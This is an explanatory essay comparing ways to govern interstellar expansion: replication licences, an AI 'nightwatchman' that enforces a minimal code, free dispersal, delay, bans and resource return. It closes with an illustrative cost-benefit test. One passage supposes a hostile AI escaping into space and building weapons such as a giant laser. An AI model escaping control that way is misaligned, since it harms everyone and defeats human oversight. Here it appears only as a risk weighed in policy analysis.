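Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario's main argument, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The supplement covers what happens afterwards, when humanity divides up space, and suggests that a nightwatchman on each probe could stop colonies from seizing others' resources.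 According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team left space out of the main text because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Forethought widened the nightwatchman's job from guarding property to preventing catastrophe and cruelty. It also credits an earlier version of the idea to a forum comment by Aviel Parrack.

A guard that protects property also protects whatever distribution it starts with. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario lets people sell their claims to space, so those who were rich when advanced AI arrived could buy up galaxies and keep them permanently. The essay compares this with Russia after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners gained control within a decade. It reports that the supplement considers a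 waiting period before sales and a staged release of space (10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium). The essay argues instead for banning sales altogether, or for allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and leaving each further shell to a later decision. A keyholder could enforce such stages by leaving more distant stars out of its licences.

### The price of a guard

Forethought wants people to settle the final version of the nightwatchman's code only after careful reflection, because the nightwatchman would lock it in. Some rival plans would lock in much more. For example, filling the universe with identical blissful minds would give up diversity, and letting one wise AI make every important decision would give up freedom.

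Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw in their design. Using several designs would prevent one flaw from disabling every guard, but Forethought notes that it would also make at least one bad design more likely. If each design had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, a fleet with one design would have a 1% chance of losing all its guards. A fleet split equally between ten designs would have almost no chance of losing them all, but a 9.6% chance of losing at least a tenth of them. Ten designs would be nearly ten times as dangerous as one if physics allowed a single unguarded system to destroy everyone, but much safer if the damage stayed local.

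Forethought asks for extreme reliability, with the expected number of failures across all civilizations and the whole future far below one. If that number is to stay at 0.01 for 100 billion systems over 10 million years, each system can have a failure rate of at most 10<sup>−20</sup> per year. Each nightwatchman could then have at most a 10<sup>−13</sup> chance of failing over the whole 10 million years, the same as the earlier calculation allowed a replication lock for a single copy.

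The nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance to detect superweapons, interstellar launches and attempts to blind it, and might have to monitor every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that this could make the future less valuable to people who care about privacy or self-determination. Forethought would not trust any present-day government with such tools, because they could be used to find dissidents as well as terrorists. Its support depends on whether engineers can build an AI that provably enforces the narrow code and nothing else, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees of this. Nobody could prove the same about a keyholder made up of people.

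The surveillance would be temporary if the nightwatchmen switched themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact. Forethought notes that on some plausible cosmological theories, most lives will come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under a nightwatchman. But the later societies would still have developed under its code.

A nightwatchman may need a keyholder too. Forethought wants it to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a universal vote, but does not explain how a nightwatchman thousands of light years away would recognise those authorities. The obvious method is a digital signature, but whoever held the signing key could rewrite the law in every settlement within reach, which is far more power than control over copying. Forethought expects few updates, because scientists should understand the physical dangers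 before expansion begins. The origin could leave out the key, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the code.

Stone suggests limiting power differently, by capping the resources any settlement may own. The cap would be below the amount needed to cause a galactic catastrophe, and only an enforcer could exceed it. Because settlements might pool their resources, the enforcer would have to oversee their communications and borders. Stone worries that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself, and he sees a deep tension with free will. Leaving enforcement to neighbouring settlements would work only until a few of them decided the cap was foolish. He also quotes a milder idea from Jacob Watts, a monitoring system that deletes everything irrelevant and can only raise the alarm. The cap would not replace replication licences, because it would work only against catastrophes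 that require huge amounts of energy, and a self-replicating weapon might start small.

### Free dispersal

An origin could also launch its probes without locks and let settlers govern themselves. Nobody would hold a veto, and the expansion would continue even if the origin died. The settlements' independence might become permanent, which would also be a form of lock-in, but no single authority would choose their values.

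Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends a diverse future in space against Phil Torres, who argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge into many posthuman species and live in perpetual fear of war. Ćirković replies that attackers would face long delays and severe supply problems, that defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal, and that billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. He also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so beings that no longer evolve that way should leave it behind. This seems too quick, because selection on Hanson's frontier requires only that colonists differ and compete, whether or not they have genes.

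Ćirković thinks Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons are fantasy. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least tens of millions of years and all the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. But a catastrophe that spreads by itself, such as vacuum decay, might need much less energy to start. Ćirković considers vacuum decay pure speculation, while Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger it deliberately. Stone puts the chance that galaxy-ending dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". He quotes Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

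Replication licences would do little to prevent vacuum decay, because a settlement could trigger it with an experiment, without copying a probe. Someone who fears vacuum decay more than other risks therefore has reason to prefer a nightwatchman to either licences or free dispersal.

Letting probes spread freely might also concentrate power. Forethought warns that a country or company that grabs unowned resources in the solar system could make a temporary technological lead permanent. It could then launch first and claim most of the stars.

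### Waiting until people have thought

If the rules for expansion are hard to get right, the origin could reflect for a long time before launching anything. Forethought suggests this delay for the nightwatchman, perhaps lasting until technology is close to its limits. On Bostrom's figures, waiting even 10,000 years would lose very little of expansion's potential value.

Getting everyone to wait is harder. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that serious delays sometimes require more agreement between countries than is feasible, and recommends settling in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons in space. Alexander makes a similar point about agreements to slow AI. The START and New START arms treaties lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If 20 powers could launch a self-replicating probe, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of breaking an agreement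 to wait, the agreement would have about a 14% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years.

One early launch could defeat the purpose of licensing. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a world in which friendly AIs stay on Earth because the companies or governments that control them have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped into space could then use the resources there to build weapons, such as a giant laser.

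A long delay therefore needs an authority that can stop launches everywhere, and that authority might not want to give up its power when the reflection ends. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes that major new institutions should expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join, and negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later. A launch authority or a licensing office could begin on similar terms, but settlers 50,000 light years away could not vote on renewing the licensing office.

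### Staying home

The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney goes further in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, reports that Deudney supports space science, asteroid defence and satellites that monitor treaties, but wants humanity to refrain from colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space. Colonies might fight each other or Earth, and one could steer an asteroid into its enemy. Deudney also fears that hostile colonies could push even a democratic world government towards tyranny, whereas one with no outside enemies would have little need to concentrate military power.

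Crawford agrees that lawless expansion is too dangerous. But he argues that humanity will need a federal world government anyway to deal with threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and that this government could expand into space. Each colony would join the federation when it was founded and keep control of its local affairs. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 in this way, and Crawford notes that none of them has lapsed into totalitarianism. He acknowledges the Civil War and the recent strain on American democracy.

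Distance is no obstacle to Crawford's plan within the solar system. A message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. But a message to Tau Ceti takes 12 years, so the same comparison counts against a federation of stars. An origin could therefore adopt Crawford's plan within the solar system and still need another safeguard for interstellar probes.

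Ćirković objects that staying on Earth is dangerous too. He cites a traditional estimate of one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction, or about 1% over a million years and 10% over 10 million. A civilization able to build interstellar probes could presumably deflect asteroids, so its real risk would be smaller. His political argument, which is harder to answer, is that diversity will also grow on Earth, so if diversity leads to war, rulers would have to suppress it there as well. Ćirković argues that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. The same objection would apply to a keyholder that licensed only one set of goals.

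Aliens would also weaken the case for a ban. If humanity doesn't expand into space, other species may settle the stars instead, and if Torres is right that expansion breeds aggression, Earth would be an easy target. Stone agrees that aliens would put pressure on humanity to expand quickly.

Stone does not consider staying in the solar system a serious option, because it gives up so many resources. But he can imagine people changing their minds about what space is for. Countries once expected to mine Antarctica and now preserve it mainly for wildlife and science. People might also choose to live in virtual worlds run by machines, with no way to affect anything outside. This option depends on whether digital people can be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

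### Bringing the resources home

Sending harvesting machines instead of settlers would keep control at home, and *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* argues that it would also avoid wars between civilizations with no common government. This would suit a government that wants power for itself, but one that wants as many happy lives as possible might prefer settlers who share its values, because shipping resources home would waste some of them. A commenter adds that a government that could permanently lock in the settlers' values would have less reason to keep direct control.

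The home government also has to expect to last until the cargo arrives, and a shipment from 50,000 light years away would take 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Harvesting machines may also be harder to defend than an established settlement.

Harvesters that copy themselves would still need protection against runaway replication, so this policy might work best together with licences. A licence lock is most reliable when nobody lives nearby who could build a factory without one. But one government would then control both the signing key and the wealth of every star it reached.

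### The choices side by side

No published source rates these policies together. The entries below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Policy | Protection against runaway replication | Who gains power | What it could fix | If the origin dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication licences | Good against accidents, weak against skilled settlers | The keyholder | The goals in the licensed design | Copying stops, unless a successor or advance licences remain |
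| Nightwatchman | Very good, unless the design has a flaw | Whoever writes or updates the code | The minimal code | The guards carry on |
| Free dispersal | Whatever settlers can provide for themselves | Whoever arrives first | The first division of the stars | Expansion carries on |
| Delay | Complete while everyone waits | Whoever can stop launches | Nothing directly | Expansion never begins |
| Ban on settlement | Complete while everyone obeys | Whoever can stop launches | The decision to stay home | Nobody is left |
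| Resource return | Depends on the harvesters' locks | The home government | The home government's control | Nobody is left to use the cargo |

### A test for licences

Licences are worth having if they reduce the expected loss from runaway replication by more than the expected losses they cause through misuse, a permanent halt and delay. If a loss of 1 means losing the entire value of a good future, the condition is

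(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × R > m × M + h × H + D

Here *p<sub>0</sub>* is the chance of runaway replication without licences, *p<sub>1</sub>* is the chance with them, and *R* is the loss if it happens. The chance that a keyholder misuses its power is *m*, and the chance of a permanent halt is *h*. *M* and *H* are the losses in those cases, and *D* is the loss from delay.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose licences cut the risk of a runaway that destroys everything from 30% to 5%, which saves 0.25. If misuse has a 20% chance and would lose 0.8, and a halt has a 10% chance and would lose 0.9, the cost is

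0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.25

The benefit and harm of licences are equal, so if licences caused even a small delay, the harm would outweigh the benefit. Halving the chance of misuse to 10% lowers the harm to 0.17, which is 0.08 less than the benefit. Splitting the key among keyholders who are hard to capture might reduce the chance of misuse that much.

Delay can reverse the result again. On Bostrom's figures, a delay of 10 million years loses at most 0.01. If every copy in a disc 50,000 light years in radius had to report home for a licence, the average star would be settled about 125 million years late. The loss would be up to 0.125, which is more than the 0.08 gained. Requiring reports only within 1,000 light years of home would add a delay of 100,000 years and lose about 0.0001, but the keyholder would then have less control over the rest of the Galaxy.

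The test should count only the misuse that licences add. If a faction would have a 10% chance of dominating the Galaxy even without licences, and licences raise that to 20%, then *m* is 10%.

The size of the original danger matters even more. With *m* at 10% and the other figures unchanged, licences are worthwhile only if they cut the runaway risk by at least 17 percentage points. If the whole risk is 1%, they cannot be worthwhile unless the combined loss from misuse, halts and delay is below 0.01. Wiley uses a comparison with cancer to estimate the risk of an accident at about 4 in a million, so anyone who accepts that estimate would have to base the case for licences on sabotage or racing.

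A nightwatchman avoids the halt because it doesn't need a living origin. With the original figures and the same protection, its expected loss would be 0.16 and its net benefit 0.09. It would be worth having as long as the chance of misuse was below about 31%. But a corrupted nightwatchman could control settlers' daily lives as well as their copying, so misuse might be worse. If misuse destroyed all the value of the future, the limit would fall to 25%.

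### Facts and values in dispute

Deudney and Crawford want much the same things, including peace and freedom from tyranny. They disagree mainly about whether people can build institutions good enough to govern space. Deudney thinks they probably can't. If he is right, licences are a poor remedy, because a licensing office is an institution that would have to work well for millions of years. Someone who shares his pessimism has more reason to oppose launching probes than to license them. Crawford's optimism about federations supports dividing the signing key among several holders more than giving it to one.

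Torres and Ćirković disagree about values as well as about the factual question of whether diversity leads to war. Ćirković quotes Torres as accepting "the minor cost of some civilizational freedoms" for security, but he considers the suppression of personal freedom comparable to personal extinction, or worse. If a galactic tyranny is worse than having no future at all, *M* could be 1.5. The original estimate of the harm from licences then rises from 0.25 to 0.39, and halving the chance of misuse lowers it only to 0.24, barely below the benefit. Ćirković might reject the whole test, since he doesn't think settlement has to be justified by its consequences.

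Stone's position depends mostly on facts. He would worry less if galactic catastrophes proved impossible, or if advanced civilizations reliably came to share the same morals, or at least enough of the same morals to avoid dangerous experiments. He wants any plan to preserve free will, avoid mass suffering and make good use of the universe's resources, but he declines to choose a favourite because he does not want to help lock one in.

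Forethought's support for the nightwatchman depends on whether engineers can guarantee that it will stay within its code. Parrack long opposed governing space for fear of lock-in and tyranny, but became more open to it after concluding that catastrophe was a greater danger, and good governance more achievable, than Parrack had thought. Parrack would still want later generations to be able to amend the definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny".

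Disagreements about future people mainly affect *H*, the loss from a halt. Someone who cares mostly about people who already exist might put *H* at 0.1 instead of 0.9. That lowers the estimated loss under licences from 0.25 to 0.17, so they pass the test without any improvement in the keyholder. Someone who expects most distant settlements to be miserable might count a halt as a benefit.
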